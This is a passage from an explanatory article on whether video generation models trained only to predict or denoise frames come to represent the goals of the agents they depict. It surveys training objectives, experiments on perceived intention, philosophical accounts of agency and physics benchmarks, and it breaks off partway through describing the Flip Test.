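# Do video generators learn goals? Goal-directed behaviour in models trained only to predict or denoise video

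## How video generators are trained, and what it would mean for one to represent a goal

A video generator is a neural network that produces video from a text prompt, a starting image, earlier frames or a mix of these. OpenAI introduced Sora in February 2024, and Kuaishou's Kling, Runway's Gen-3 and Google's Veo 2 followed within the year, according to *Wan* (2025), Alibaba's technical report on its family of open models. The people, animals and game characters in the clips often seem to want things, as when a hand goes to a cup or a dog runs round a fence to get at a ball. In basic training, engineers adjust the network until it does well at either predicting the next frame of a video or removing noise from a clip. Neither task includes a reward for reaching a cup or a ball.

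Researchers disagree about whether a network can learn anything about goals this way. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use the phrases "trained only to predict" and "represents a goal" loosely.

### Predicting the next frame

Next-frame prediction means training a model to produce the following frame from the frames before it. The training program takes a real clip, gives the network frames 1 to n, and compares the network's output with the real frame n+1. It then changes the network's internal weights slightly so that the error shrinks, and repeats this over a very large number of clips. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, write the task as a probability:

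P(frame n+1, given frames 1 to n and action n)

The action might be a key press if the footage comes from a game, but a model without controls receives no action as input. To generate video, the program adds the predicted frame to the sequence and runs the model again to predict the next one.

Wang and colleagues call this open-loop learning. The network passively observes a large amount of footage, with no reinforcement learning (training by reward) and no policy (a component that chooses actions). They also point out that many such models keep no separate summary of the situation and use the record of past frames instead. In those models, a character's goal can affect later frames only if it can be recovered from the past frames or the prompt.

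### Removing noise

The mainstream of text-to-video generation uses a denoising objective instead: the model learns to recover a clean clip from one to which the training program has added random noise. In the older version, which Melnik, Ljubljanac and colleagues (2024), in *Video Diffusion Models*, set out, the network predicts the noise itself. Many newer models use a variant named flow matching. Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026), in *Video Models Reason Early*, give it in a compact form. Call the clean clip x_0, draw random noise of the same size, and pick a noise level t between 0 and 1. The noisy clip is then

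x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·noise

At t = 0 this is the original clip and at t = 1 it is pure static. As t rises, the mixture changes at the rate noise − x_0, which goes by the name of velocity. The network receives x_t and t, usually with a caption, and outputs a predicted velocity v. The training loss is the squared difference between v and the true velocity. (Some papers, *Wan* among them, run t the other way, with the clean clip at t = 1.)

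Generation starts from pure noise, the seed, and follows the predicted velocity backwards in small steps until t reaches 0. Newman and colleagues used 40 steps for one version of Wan. At any step a single subtraction gives the clean-sample estimate, the model's guess at what the finished video will be:

clean-sample estimate = x_t − t·v

If v were exactly right, this would give (1 − t)·x_0 + t·noise − t·noise + t·x_0, which is x_0. In practice, the estimate is blurry early on and settles into the final video as t falls. Newman and colleagues decoded these estimates before the video was finished to see which way a figure in a maze was heading.

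The early blur arises because many different clips, each with suitable noise, could have produced the same x_t, and the network has to give one answer for all of them. *Denoising* (Milanfar and Delbracio, 2024) gives the standard two-line proof of what the best answer is. Let g be the guess and m the mean of all the clean clips compatible with x_t, weighted by their probability.

Expected squared error = |g|² − 2·g·m + a constant that does not depend on g.

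Its derivative with respect to g is 2g − 2m, which is zero only at g = m.

So the best guess under squared error is the average. *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise gives the mean velocity as the minimiser of the flow-matching loss, and subtracting t times that mean from x_t gives the mean clean clip. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) gives the weights in the average for images. Each clean image x is weighted by how common it is in the data, multiplied by a factor that decreases with its distance from the noisy input. In the notation used here, that factor is exp(−|x_t − (1 − t)·x|² / 2t²).

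A small example makes the behaviour visible. Suppose a figure passes a wall on the right in half of the training clips and on the left in the other half, and reduce each clip to one number, +1 for right and −1 for left. Let the noisy value be 0.5. At noise level 0.9 the weights come to about 53% right and 47% left, so the best guess is 0.06, which corresponds to a faint figure on both sides of the wall. With the same noisy value at level 0.5 the weights are 88% and 12% and the guess is 0.76. At level 0.2 the left-hand route has practically no weight and the guess is 1. Generation takes many small steps, and the average narrows as the noise comes off, which is how a finished clip can show one definite route although every estimate along the way was an average. (Wan does all this on a compressed version of the video, a quarter of the frames and an eighth of the height and width, so a decoded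 early estimate need not look like a neat double exposure.)

The averaging property by itself implies little about goals. The ideal estimate depends only on which clips are in the data and how often they appear. If the hand gets to the cup in nine out of ten compatible clips, the estimate leans towards a hand at the cup, whatever the people in those clips intended. The formula determines this estimate but not how a network computes it. Applied literally to a finite training set, the formula would also make every generation end on one of the training clips, so a new scene depends on how the network approximates the average where it has no matching footage. The network could do so by tracking what the person is trying to do or by matching movements, and the loss function does not determine which.

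### One frame at a time, or all frames together

Wan starts with noise in every frame of a clip, typically 81 frames at high resolution, and denoises them all together. Its attention mechanism lets every part of every frame exchange information with every other part, so the dog's first stride and last position take shape at the same time, and each constrains the other.

A model that generates video frame by frame produces the dog's first stride from only the prompt and earlier frames. If the dog is already heading towards the ball, the information that the ball is its destination must have come from one of those two sources. A path that suits its ending is therefore easier to interpret as foresight in this kind of model than in one that generates the beginning and the ending at the same time. Wang and colleagues make a related criticism of all-at-once models, arguing that they lose the ability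 to infer causes along a sequence because their attention runs in both directions.

The two designs can also be combined. Diffusion models for video usually handle a fixed number of frames, as Melnik and colleagues note, and one way to get longer videos is to generate them in blocks, starting each block from the end of the last. The model then generates the frames within a block together and the blocks in order.

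### What "trained only on" leaves open

The descriptions "trained only on prediction" and "trained only on denoising" identify a system's loss function, but give much less information about its inputs or what happens to the model after this training.

Captions are the most obvious way for information about goals to reach a video generator from outside the video. Wan's training loss takes the caption as an input alongside the noisy clip. The Alibaba team found the text on the original webpages too simple, so they built a separate model to write dense captions and compared it with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on ten dimensions, including actions and events. Purpose was not one of the ten, but captions can still convey it, because ordinary phrases like "reaches for the cup" name a target. The captioning model also contains a language model, Qwen, and another network trained on text, umT5, turns Wan's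 captions into numbers, so whatever those networks learned about purposes from text can reach the video model too. Wang and colleagues raise the same difficulty for physics. When a generated apple falls, it may fall because the model captures the dynamics of the scene or because the prompt said so. Similarly, if the prompt asks for a thief to take a wallet, the resulting video doesn't show whether the model represents the thief's goal or only follows the prompt.

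People with purposes act in the footage, film it and select it. Alibaba filters its training videos for natural, complete and substantial motion. It reduces the share of interviews and of aerial shots where only the camera moves, and excludes crowded streets and shaky amateur recordings. Selecting for complete motion may well favour actions that achieve their purpose, in which case successful actions are more common in the training data than in life.

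After its initial training, Wan is fine-tuned on millions of clips ranked highest for image quality and movement, but it is still learning to imitate footage. Other methods go beyond imitation. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) adapts policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning, to flow-matching models, so that training pushes the model towards outputs that score well on a chosen reward. If the reward measures how well a clip matches the prompt "a dog catches a ball", clips in which the dog catches the ball score higher, so training now favours clips in which the goal is reached.

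Outsiders cannot tell how much of this applies to most commercial models. *Wan* lists Sora, Kling, Gen-3 and Veo 2 as closed-source, and singles out Meta's Movie Gen as a commercial project that detailed its training. When Wang and colleagues write that video models involve no reinforcement learning, they are describing the general recipe, and nobody outside Google or OpenAI can check whether Veo or Sora followed it. Experiments on an open model such as Wan can provide evidence about what denoising teaches, subject to the reservation about captions. Tests of Veo or Sora provide evidence about how the product behaves, but only weak evidence about the effects of the training objective.

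### A purposeful look, a represented goal, a goal of its own

People make at least three different claims, often together, about a clip in which a dog runs round a fence and picks up a ball.

One claim is that the clip looks goal-directed, which concerns the output and its effect on viewers. A stricter claim is that the motion is goal-directed, meaning that it changes with the position of the target and any obstacles so that the figure still reaches the target. A single clip cannot establish this, so someone has to move the target (a ball, for example) and the obstacles (such as a fence) and generate new clips.

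Another claim is that the model represents the goal of the depicted agent, meaning the person, animal, robot or character shown in the video. A goal representation is information inside the model about what the depicted agent is trying to achieve, and it must affect how the model continues the video. A network might contain information about where a ball is, and even that dogs like balls, without this affecting where the dog in the video goes. The alternative explanation is that the model relies on a surface pattern, a regularity of appearance or movement that predicts the next frames without reference to a goal. For instance, dogs in the training clips mostly move towards round objects on grass. A model with a goal representation could also correctly show a dog straining for the ball and missing, because it would still represent the dog's goal when the dog fails.

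The strongest claim is that the model has a goal of its own. The dog example gives this very little support. An animator can draw a thief without wanting to steal, and a generator that draws a chess game would have to represent both players' opposing aims, which it could hardly share. Engineers used the training loss to select the network's weights, but it does not follow that the network aims for a low loss.

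Judging what is inside a model from the look of its clips calls for caution, because people readily see living beings in moving shapes. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes by photographing two cardboard triangles and a disc, shifting them slightly between exposures. The shapes moved in and around a rectangle with a flap for a door. Heider and Simmel asked 34 undergraduate women to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she slipped into calling the large triangle "he". The other 33 saw living beings, mostly people and in two cases birds, and 19 of them told a connected story, typically about two men and a woman. In a second group of 36, 35 described the large triangle with words such as "aggressive" or "bully", though this group had been told in advance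 to treat the shapes as persons.

The cardboard shapes had no goals, so motion that looks purposeful does not show that the moving thing has a purpose. But Heider and Simmel had purposes in mind for the shapes when they planned the scenes, and their own outline has the large triangle fighting and chasing. Someone who believes that video generators represent goals could argue that a generator plays the same role as Heider and Simmel, and that it too must represent the goals to produce such motion.

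The third part of the experiment is evidence against that reply. Heider and Simmel showed the film backwards to another 44 women, and all but two again saw human actions. Nobody had planned a story for the reversed film, and the viewers supplied quite different ones, including a prisoner escaping his executioners and a married couple quarrelling over a child. The evidence is weaker because Heider and Simmel had asked this group what kind of person each shape was, which invites a human story. Still, it suggests that motion can look purposeful even when nobody designed it to.

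The look of a clip is therefore still some evidence, though weak. Researchers now commonly use a set of twelve short animations of two triangles. In some, the triangles drift at random; in others, they act together or move in ways meant to suggest mental states. *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution of Intentionality* notes that viewers' use of intention words varies with the type of movement. The impression of intention therefore depends on something in the motion. But footage of people and animals is full of that kind of motion, and a network that copied it well would produce the impression whether or not it represented any goals.

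### The intentional stance

Some philosophers would say it is a mistake to search for something behind the motion. Daniel Dennett, in *Intentional Systems* (1971), defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He later described this method as one of three stances. *Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books, gives his examples: people take a physical stance towards the weather and expect it to obey the laws of physics, a design stance towards a computer and expect it to do what its makers built it for, and an intentional stance towards an organism, or even a thermostat, and expect it to act rationally on its beliefs in pursuit of its goals. Dennett argued that a system really does have beliefs and goals if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour, and that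 nothing further is needed.

Dennett denied that this makes goals merely a useful fiction. Stich reports in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism* that Dennett came to regret the label "instrumentalism" and regarded himself as a realist of a sort, because he thought the patterns were really there. In a passage reproduced on Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett argues that human affairs contain patterns that persist through all sorts of physical disturbance, and that people describe these patterns in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. An observer who knew only the physics would be amazed when a prediction made in those terms came true.

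On this view, the test for a video generator is strict, but it is a test of behaviour. One clip of a dog fetching a ball would not pass. Neither would Heider and Simmel's film, which runs the same way every time and so cannot respond to a new situation. With a generator, an experimenter can move the ball, raise the fence or put a second dog in the way, and see how the output changes. If "the dog wants the ball" keeps predicting the result, the depicted dog has a goal in the only sense Dennett recognised. Whether the generator has a goal is a separate question even for Dennett, because the design stance ("it draws what clips like this usually show") may predict the generator's output just as well.

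The opposing view, which Stich associates with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, is that beliefs and desires are real only if the internal states that cause behaviour divide up in roughly the same way as in everyday psychology. The definition of a goal representation given above is closer to Fodor's view, because it requires information inside the model that affects the model's output. The same disagreement arose on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, under a post titled *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter*. One objection was that the intentional stance explains the human concept of agency well enough but cannot support arguments about AI risk, which need evidence on mechanisms or trends. One reply was to require that the ascribed goals predict behaviour in conditions unlike those already observed, and to expect that any description that meets this requirement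 will have to mirror the internal causes of the behaviour.

If that answer is right, the two philosophies would mostly agree in practice, because a generator that handled enough strange fences would be unlikely to rely on surface patterns alone. If it is wrong, two generators could draw identical dogs in every test even though only one of them represented the dog's goal. To tell them apart, researchers would need probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from a network's internal activations, and experiments that change those activations to see where the dog goes.

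## The view that predicting purposeful behaviour requires learning purposes

A training loss with no term for goals can still favour networks that infer them. Much of what happens in a video depends on what someone in it is trying to do, so a model that can identify that goal should predict the next frames better and get a lower loss. People who hold this view expect goal representations to appear as a by-product of good prediction.

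### The sum over goals

Let g stand for a goal that the depicted agent might have. Probability theory then gives

p(future | past) = sum over g of p(g | past) · p(future | g, past)

Here "past" means the frames so far and any prompt. The first factor is the probability of each goal given what the figure has done. The second is the probability of a continuation if the figure has that goal.

The equation holds for any g, even one irrelevant to movement, such as the colour of the figure's clothes, so the argument also needs the empirical premise that goals are unusually useful to sum over. There are decent grounds for this premise, since a scene usually offers only a few plausible goals, and a goal tends to stay the same while posture, speed and direction change. Knowing the goal and the layout of the room also makes much of the remaining path predictable.

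Imagine a floor of square tiles, eleven tiles wide, seen from above. A figure starts in the middle of the bottom row and moves one tile at a time, up, down, left or right. Target A is three tiles to the left of the start and five up, and target B is three tiles to the right and five up, so each is eight steps away. The figure takes two steps up and one step left. If it is going to A, it has five steps to go, for a total of eight, so it has wasted none. If it is going to B, it has seven steps to go, for a total of ten, so it has wasted two.

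Suppose that A and B were equally likely at the start, and that the probability of a path falls as exp(−wasted steps). Then

odds of A against B = exp(0) / exp(−2) = e² ≈ 7.4

which is a probability of 88% for A. This is inverse planning: inferring a goal by asking which goal would make the observed path efficient. The answer depends on the footage as well as the path. If the figures in the training clips wander more, so that each wasted step counts half as much, the odds drop to 2.7 to 1, or 73%. If nine figures in ten go to B, the left step raises A only to 45%.

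If the figure now takes one of the shortest routes, all equally likely, we can predict its next step. Ten such routes lead to A, and four of them begin with a step left, so the chance of a left step is 0.88 × 0.4, or about 35%.

Suppose a wall now runs across the row just below the targets, with a one-tile gap at each end. The shortest route to A goes through the left-hand gap and takes twelve steps. The figure's three steps still fit that route perfectly and still waste two steps on the way to B, so the probability of A stays at 88%. But the predicted path now goes left past A's column, through the gap, and then two tiles back to the right.

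Finally, if the right-hand gap is closed, the figure can reach either target only through the left-hand gap. A step left then fits both targets equally well, so the odds fall to even, although the figure has made the same moves as before.

| Floor | Probability of A | Next step left | Next step up | Next step right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 88% | 35% | 58% | 7% |
| Wall, gap at each end | 88% | 70% | 19% | 10% |
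| Wall, gap on the left only | 50% | 80% | 20% | 0% |

On the last floor, the next few steps are easier to predict than before because the figure will go through the gap and turn right. The ending is harder to predict because the figure may stop at A or walk on to B.

On the floor without a wall, using the left step reduces the training loss. If an ending at A counts as +1 and an ending at B as −1, the best prediction without that step is 0, with an expected squared error of 1. A model that uses the step predicts 0.76, which lowers the expected squared error to 0.42. Training therefore favours any computation that extracts the information in that step.

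### Does the network have to compute the sum?

The left-hand side of the equation contains no g, so a network could produce the numbers in the table without computing a probability for A. A video generator need not carry out the two steps explicitly, although some systems do. *IntentVLM* (2026), for instance, describes a program with one module that proposes candidate goals and another that picks the goal that best explains the behaviour.

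The best reply is that, given varied footage and limited capacity, representing goals may be the most compact way for a network to predict well. A network could in principle memorise what figures do in each layout, but there are too many layouts. On a floor of ten tiles by ten, a figure and two targets can stand in 970,200 different arrangements, even without walls. A method that estimates the goal and then finds a route covers all of them with the same few quantities.

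That is an assumption about what is easy for networks to learn, and it is weaker than the equation makes it look. A network could learn a rule that neither memorises every layout nor infers goals, such as "follow the wall to the nearest gap, then go to the nearest object". On the floor with two gaps, this rule sends the figure to A by the right route without using the figure's goal. It fails on the floor with one gap, where it always stops the figure at A, although about half of the figures should walk on to B. If clips like that are rare in the training data, these errors add almost nothing to the training loss.

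Supporters of the view have acknowledged the general problem. Janus's *Simulators* (2022), an Alignment Forum post, compares learning from data to guessing the laws of physics, and concedes that many different "laws" may fit the training data equally well but make different predictions outside it.

### From language models to world simulators

Researchers made this argument about text before applying it to video. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) described writing simply, as a process in which a person forms an intention from their beliefs and desires and then writes something to carry it out. A language model trains only on the writing. Andreas claimed that current models, while predicting the next word, sometimes infer rough and partial representations of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then affect the model's writing as a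 person's intentions affect theirs.

Andreas illustrated this with an invented encyclopedia. One type of author believes a set of propositions A, another believes a different set B, and a third believes everything in both. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, with no information about who wrote them, and trained a small recurrent network on them. A linear probe on the network's internal state at the fifth token of new articles could recover the type of author with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time.

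This is the same as the sum over goals, but taken over authors instead. It shows that a model trained only to predict can learn a hidden variable that nobody labelled. But in this tiny setup, believing A amounts to writing sentences from list A, so the experiment cannot distinguish a representation of the author's belief from a running record of which list the sentences came from.

Real text gives a slightly better example. Andreas reviews a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. A single neuron predicted whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy, and fixing that neuron at a high or low value changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. The wish to praise or condemn a product is closer to a purpose than a list of propositions is. But that wish shows in almost every sentence of a review,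 whereas a figure crossing a room may give only one hint of where it is going.

The best-known claim about video came in OpenAI's technical report on Sora, *Video generation models as world simulators* (February 2024). The Sora team, inspired by language models, argued that scaling up video models was a good route to simulating real and virtual worlds, along with the "objects, animals and people" in them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is much more than a text-to-video generator* pointed out that the idea was not new, but Sora's clips made it much easier to believe.

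Most of OpenAI's evidence was about objects. People and scenery moved consistently as the camera turned, objects often persisted while out of view, and a man could leave bite marks in a burger. Only the Minecraft example was directly about choosing actions. OpenAI reported that when the prompt mentioned Minecraft, Sora could control the player "with a basic policy" while also drawing the game world. This implied that Sora had learned something about how players choose their actions. OpenAI published sample videos with the claim but no measurements, and even a player who just walks forward and turns at obstacles follows a basic policy. To show that the player was pursuing a goal, OpenAI would have had to move the goal and see whether the player changed course.

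OpenAI went further with Sora 2. *Sora 2 is here* (2025) calls earlier models overoptimistic because, if a basketball player missed a shot, the ball might teleport to the hoop. In Sora 2 the ball rebounds off the backboard, and the announcement says the model's mistakes frequently appear to be those of an "internal agent" that it is implicitly modelling. If the model were simulating a player who tries to score and fails, it would have something close to a goal representation. The basketball example doesn't establish this, because a model can draw a rebound using some physics and some footage of missed shots, without any information about what the player wanted. The announcement also reported no experiment, and outsiders will find it hard to run one because OpenAI has discontinued the Sora product.

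Survey writers have since treated the claim almost as a definition. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a video generator as an implicit world model plus a renderer, and includes planning in the world model. This description assumes that generators learn to plan, which still needs to be shown. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation in the New Era*, are more cautious. They put world modelling at the top of a five-level scale and judge that present systems excel at appearance but fall short on causal coherence. *SVBench* (2025) reports that generators can reproduce events but struggle to represent why people act as they do.

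### Simulating an agent and being one

Even if the argument is right and a generator does infer that the figure is heading for A, it doesn't follow that the generator wants the figure to get there. *Simulators* makes this point by distinguishing a simulator from its simulacra, the characters and processes it simulates. Janus defined simulators broadly enough to include models trained on pixels. The laws of physics govern a cat chasing a mouse, but the goal of catching the mouse belongs to the cat. In the same way, the network is a rule for continuing the scene, and the goals belong to the characters in it. The same network will continue a scene with a character who has the opposite goal, or introduce an obstacle that ruins the character's plan.

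Janus concluded that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of competence, up to the limit of the model's capability. So a better video generator need not show people succeeding more often, but it should depict clumsiness more accurately.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) corrects the picture of a language model as an actor who settles on a part in advance. The model instead keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and the range narrows as the conversation goes on. The paper's example is a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to have thought of an object. If the player gives up, asks for the answer and then regenerates it, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies, because it had never settled on one.

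The video equivalent is to generate several continuations of the same opening frames from different seeds. On the floor without a wall, an ideal model would send the figure to A in about 88% of them and to B in the rest. The figure has no definite target until the frames determine one. A goal representation in such a model would therefore look like a set of weighted possibilities, at least early on, and a researcher searching the network for a single definite goal could miss it.

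Shanahan and colleagues hold that the simulator itself has no goals, "not even simulated versions", and they explicitly take no position on whether the network represents its characters internally. Their account is therefore better support for the claim that a video generator has no goals of its own than for the claim that it represents goals, although people often cite it for the second claim.

Part of the case for that second claim is that, as Janus points out, nobody evaluates the consequences of text a language model generates during basic training, so nothing in the process favours influencing the world. The same is true of a video generator that only learns to denoise existing clips. This changes when developers add reinforcement learning, which scores clips the model generates. That removes one reason to rule out goals in such models, though it doesn't show that they acquire any.

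There may also be an exception for models trained without reinforcement learning. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* describes a feedback loop in which people copy a model's output, the copies get into the next training set, and the next round of training strengthens whatever computation produced that output. Generated video could return to training data in the same way. The post warns against describing this as the model wanting something.

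### How much pressure is there to learn goals?

The argument depends on goals noticeably affecting the loss, and in ordinary training clips the effect may be small. Earlier projects trimmed their videos to a standard length, and OpenAI gives four seconds as an example. Over the next half second, a walker's speed and posture predict most of what the walker will do. The goal starts to matter at a doorway or a fork, and many short clips contain neither. The figure may also fill only a few per cent of the picture. The drop in error from 1 to 0.42 applies to the figure's position, while the loss also covers the wallpaper, lighting and camera movement.

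Still, some goals take only a few seconds to achieve. A hand takes about a second to reach a cup, and the direction of the arm and the shape of the fingers reveal the target before contact. If a model learns goals from prediction at all, it should learn these short ones first, and the goals behind ten-minute errands last or never.

Captions also reduce the need to infer goals, because the caption for a training clip can describe the whole clip, including the ending. If it reads "a dog fetches a ball", then p(g | past) is already close to 1 for the ball, and the model has no goal left to infer. The model still has to predict how the dog gets round the fence, which is the other factor, p(future | g, past). A model trained with captions could therefore learn to use a goal without learning to recognise one from behaviour. The prompt given to a finished model may also contain more than the user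 typed. For Sora, OpenAI used a GPT language model to expand short prompts into long, detailed ones, so a purpose that appears in the video but not in the user's prompt could have come from the language model.

Denoising weakens the argument further, because the network receives a noisy version of the future as well as the past. In the earlier example, where a clip is reduced to a single number, a noisy value slightly closer to A favours A by only 1.13 to 1 at noise level 0.9. Combined with the 7.4 to 1 from the figure's path, that makes 8.4 to 1, so nearly all the evidence comes from the path. At level 0.5 the noisy value and the path contribute equally. At level 0.2 the noisy value alone favours A by hundreds of millions to one, which leaves nothing to infer from behaviour. Only training examples with a lot of noise push the network to work out where the figure is going, and then only if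 the opening frames are clean.

A network may also fail to learn the ideal prediction even where it would help. Andreas notes that learning hidden variables without labels often converges on the wrong ones, and suggests that even a few documents annotated with their author's beliefs and goals might help. He also points out that planning algorithms usually search through branching possibilities for as long as the problem requires, which a network with a fixed number of layers cannot do in general. A video generator runs its network many times per clip, so it has more computation available than a single pass provides, but this does not show whether it uses those passes for anything like planning.

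### What the view predicts

If the view is right, a generator's output should depend on the layout in ways that simpler rules would not predict. The floor with one gap tests this, because the figure moves exactly as it does on the other two floors and only the wall differs. When the right-hand gap closes, a model that infers goals should give A a lower probability, and the figure should walk past A to B in about half of the continuations. If the model has instead learned that "figures that step left end up at the left-hand target", the figure should still end up at A.

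The exact percentages are meaningful only for a model that has been pretrained but not fine-tuned. After fine-tuning on attractive, successful clips, a generator might show the figure going to A every time. The direction of the change between floors would then be more informative than its size. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) similarly distinguishes between the completions a language model learns in pretraining, which estimate how texts continue, and the responses it learns in instruction tuning.

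The view also implies that a character will keep pursuing its goal after failing. If a dog jumps for a ball and misses, the next frames should show it turning and trying again, from a new angle if the ball has rolled. A model could generate the common cases using rules about what usually happens after a jump, so unusual cases, such as a ball that lands on a shelf, are a better test.

Proponents of this view disagree most sharply about scale with people who think that reasoning about goals has to be built in. If prediction is enough, more footage and lower loss should steadily improve models at the points where a goal decides what happens next, with reaching and grasping ahead of longer projects. If it isn't, models should keep getting better at texture and motion while their characters' choices improve much less. Current results are compatible with either outcome. In *MindWorldBench*, Li,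 Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven generators a picture and a description of what a person in it perceived, believed or wanted, without mentioning any action. The person acted appropriately in between 11.9% and 59.5% of the videos.

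## The view that video models match surface patterns

A video generator could draw a convincing dog without any information about the dog's goal. On this view, it continues a clip by adapting similar clips from its training data, and the motion looks lifelike because it is copied from them.

Researchers have mostly developed this view for physics rather than goals. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues summarise the sceptics' case that a model can make a realistic video just by reproducing common patterns from its vast training data. They also report the argument that a model trained only on videos cannot intervene in the world, as a child does by pushing a toy, and so has trouble telling a cause from something that merely accompanies it. Goals raise the same difficulty. If a dog runs to a ball lying at its owner's feet, we can't tell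 from the footage whether the dog is after the ball or the owner. Similarly, according to the survey *World Models* (2026), video models capture regularities that correlate with physical behaviour, such as objects generally falling downwards, but do not enforce physical laws.

### Simpler explanations for purposeful motion

Anyone who claims that a generator represents a goal has to rule out at least three simpler explanations. The tiled-floor example from the previous section shows how each differs from inferring a goal. In that example, the figure has taken two steps up and one left. Target A is up and to the left of the figure's starting point, and target B is up and to the right.

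One explanation is that the model repeats the last direction of movement. On the tiled floor, the figure would then end up at the left-hand edge, three rows below A. But in most real clips, a person walking to a door is already facing it, so continuing in the same direction takes them to the door.

Another possibility is that the model moves the figure to the nearest object, or to the one that stands out most by its size, colour or position. On the open floor, the figure would go to A under this rule, as it would if the model inferred the goal. The predictions differ if the figure walks past A and heads for B. A is still nearer for several steps, so the rule would turn the figure back towards A instead of letting it continue to B.

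The model could also replay the usual ending for such a scene. Suppose 90% of the figures in the training clips end at B. A model replaying the usual ending would show the figure ending at B in 90% of continuations, whichever way it had stepped. A model that inferred the goal, using the same penalty for wasted steps as before, would send the figure to A in 45% of continuations after a step to the left but only about 1.5% after a step to the right. If the usual ending is success, replaying it would also produce optimism bias, a video model's tendency to show a task succeeding even when the given actions should make it fail.

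A clip of a dog running straight at the only ball in view fits all of these explanations, so it is not evidence that the model represents a goal.

### Coloured balls and the closest training clip

The case-based account of video models goes back to an experiment with simulated balls and blocks. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained denoising models from scratch on simulated videos, so they knew which clips each model had learned from. In the simplest videos, a ball moves at constant speed, two balls collide, or a ball is thrown sideways and falls. The team used 30,000 to 3 million clips of each kind and models of 22 to 310 million parameters. They gave each model the first three frames of a new clip and measured the error in the speed of the balls it generated.

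When the new clips had speeds and sizes within the training range, the models did almost perfectly. For constant motion, the largest of these models had an error of 0.012 after training on the most data, close to the 0.010 that the measuring method alone produces on the true video. Outside the training range, the same model's error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More data did not reliably reduce this error. A medium-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 with 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million training clips.

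Kang and colleagues also tested new combinations of familiar objects, using a busier simulator in which objects fall and collide. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which allows 70 combinations. Human judges rated 67% of the model's videos of unseen combinations as physically implausible after it had trained on 6 combinations, 18% after 30, and 10% after 60. The number of training clips also rose, from 600,000 to 6 million, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more variety from that of more data.

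Kang and colleagues found evidence in follow-up tests that the model copies training cases. They trained a model on clips of fast balls moving left to right, along with mirror images of those clips, and then showed it a slow ball. Sometimes the slow ball reversed direction. Nothing in the opening frames indicated a reversal, and a model that repeated the last direction of movement wouldn't produce one. The team suggests that the model had treated a mirrored clip as the closest match.

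Researchers compared attributes in pairs to find out which ones matter most when a video model matches a new clip to its training data. They trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then gave it a blue ball, which it turned into a square right after the opening frames. It also turned a red square into a ball. Colour took priority over shape in all 1,400 tests. The full order of priority was colour, size, velocity and shape. If generators matched clips of people in the same way, changing the colour of someone's coat could change where the generator shows them going.

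These tests support the case-based account but don't prove it. Kang and colleagues inferred the matching from the models' output and didn't examine the networks' activations. In the colour test, every red object in the training data was a ball, so the data gave the model no basis for treating colour and shape as independent. The models were also small. Some versions of Wan have 14 billion parameters, about 45 times as many as the largest model in the main speed tests.

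### Real events and the Physics-IQ benchmark

Motamed and colleagues tested video models on real footage. For their benchmark, Physics-IQ, they filmed 66 physical scenarios, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, twice each from three angles, for a total of 396 videos. A model received either a single frame or up to the first three seconds of an eight-second video, and generated the remaining five seconds. The score compares where, when and how much movement occurs in the generated and real videos, as well as their pixels. A score of 100 means that the generated video is as close to the real one as a second take of the same event.

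A version of Google's VideoPoet scored highest of the eight model versions tested, at 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, at 10.0, partly because it cut to new shots, which the benchmark penalises. Yet Sora's videos were the hardest to tell from real ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro picked out the generated video only 55.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physics, but with eight data points only a very strong correlation would have been significant. It is safer to conclude that a model can make realistic-looking videos and still do badly on physics.

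Those results are now mainly of historical interest. On the original benchmark, *Physically Plausible Video Generation via Visual-Semantic Chain-of-Events Conditioning* (2026) reports 38.3 for Wan2.2-14B, and 44.9 when the model also receives guidance on the sequence of events. *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026) introduced a revised version, partly because overlap measures can give credit for movement in the right place even when the physics is wrong. Scores on the two versions are not comparable. On the revised version, *K2V* (2026) reports 51.1 for FLUX 3 and 55.0 for its own system, in which a separate planner determines the state of the scene at chosen moments and Wan2.2 only fills in the motion between them. The system's score is therefore weak evidence about what Wan2.2 learned from denoising.

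### The Flip Test

Comparing each generated video with a recording can miss a model that produces the same plausible video for two scenes with opposite outcomes. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses counterfactual pairs, which are two test cases that are identical except for the factor being tested. In one pair, a 20-centimetre cube rests near the edge of a desk. Its centre of mass is 2.9 centimetres inside the edge in one picture and 2.9 centimetres past it in the other, so the cube should stay put in the first and fall in the second.

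There are 300 such pairs, half simulated and half realistic, covering 25 tasks. Each of eleven video models received a single picture and a prompt that named both possible outcomes. Two versions of Google's Gemini judged which outcome the video showed. A model solved a pair only if both Gemini versions identified the correct outcome in both videos, so a model that picked outcomes at random and showed them clearly would solve 25% of the pairs.

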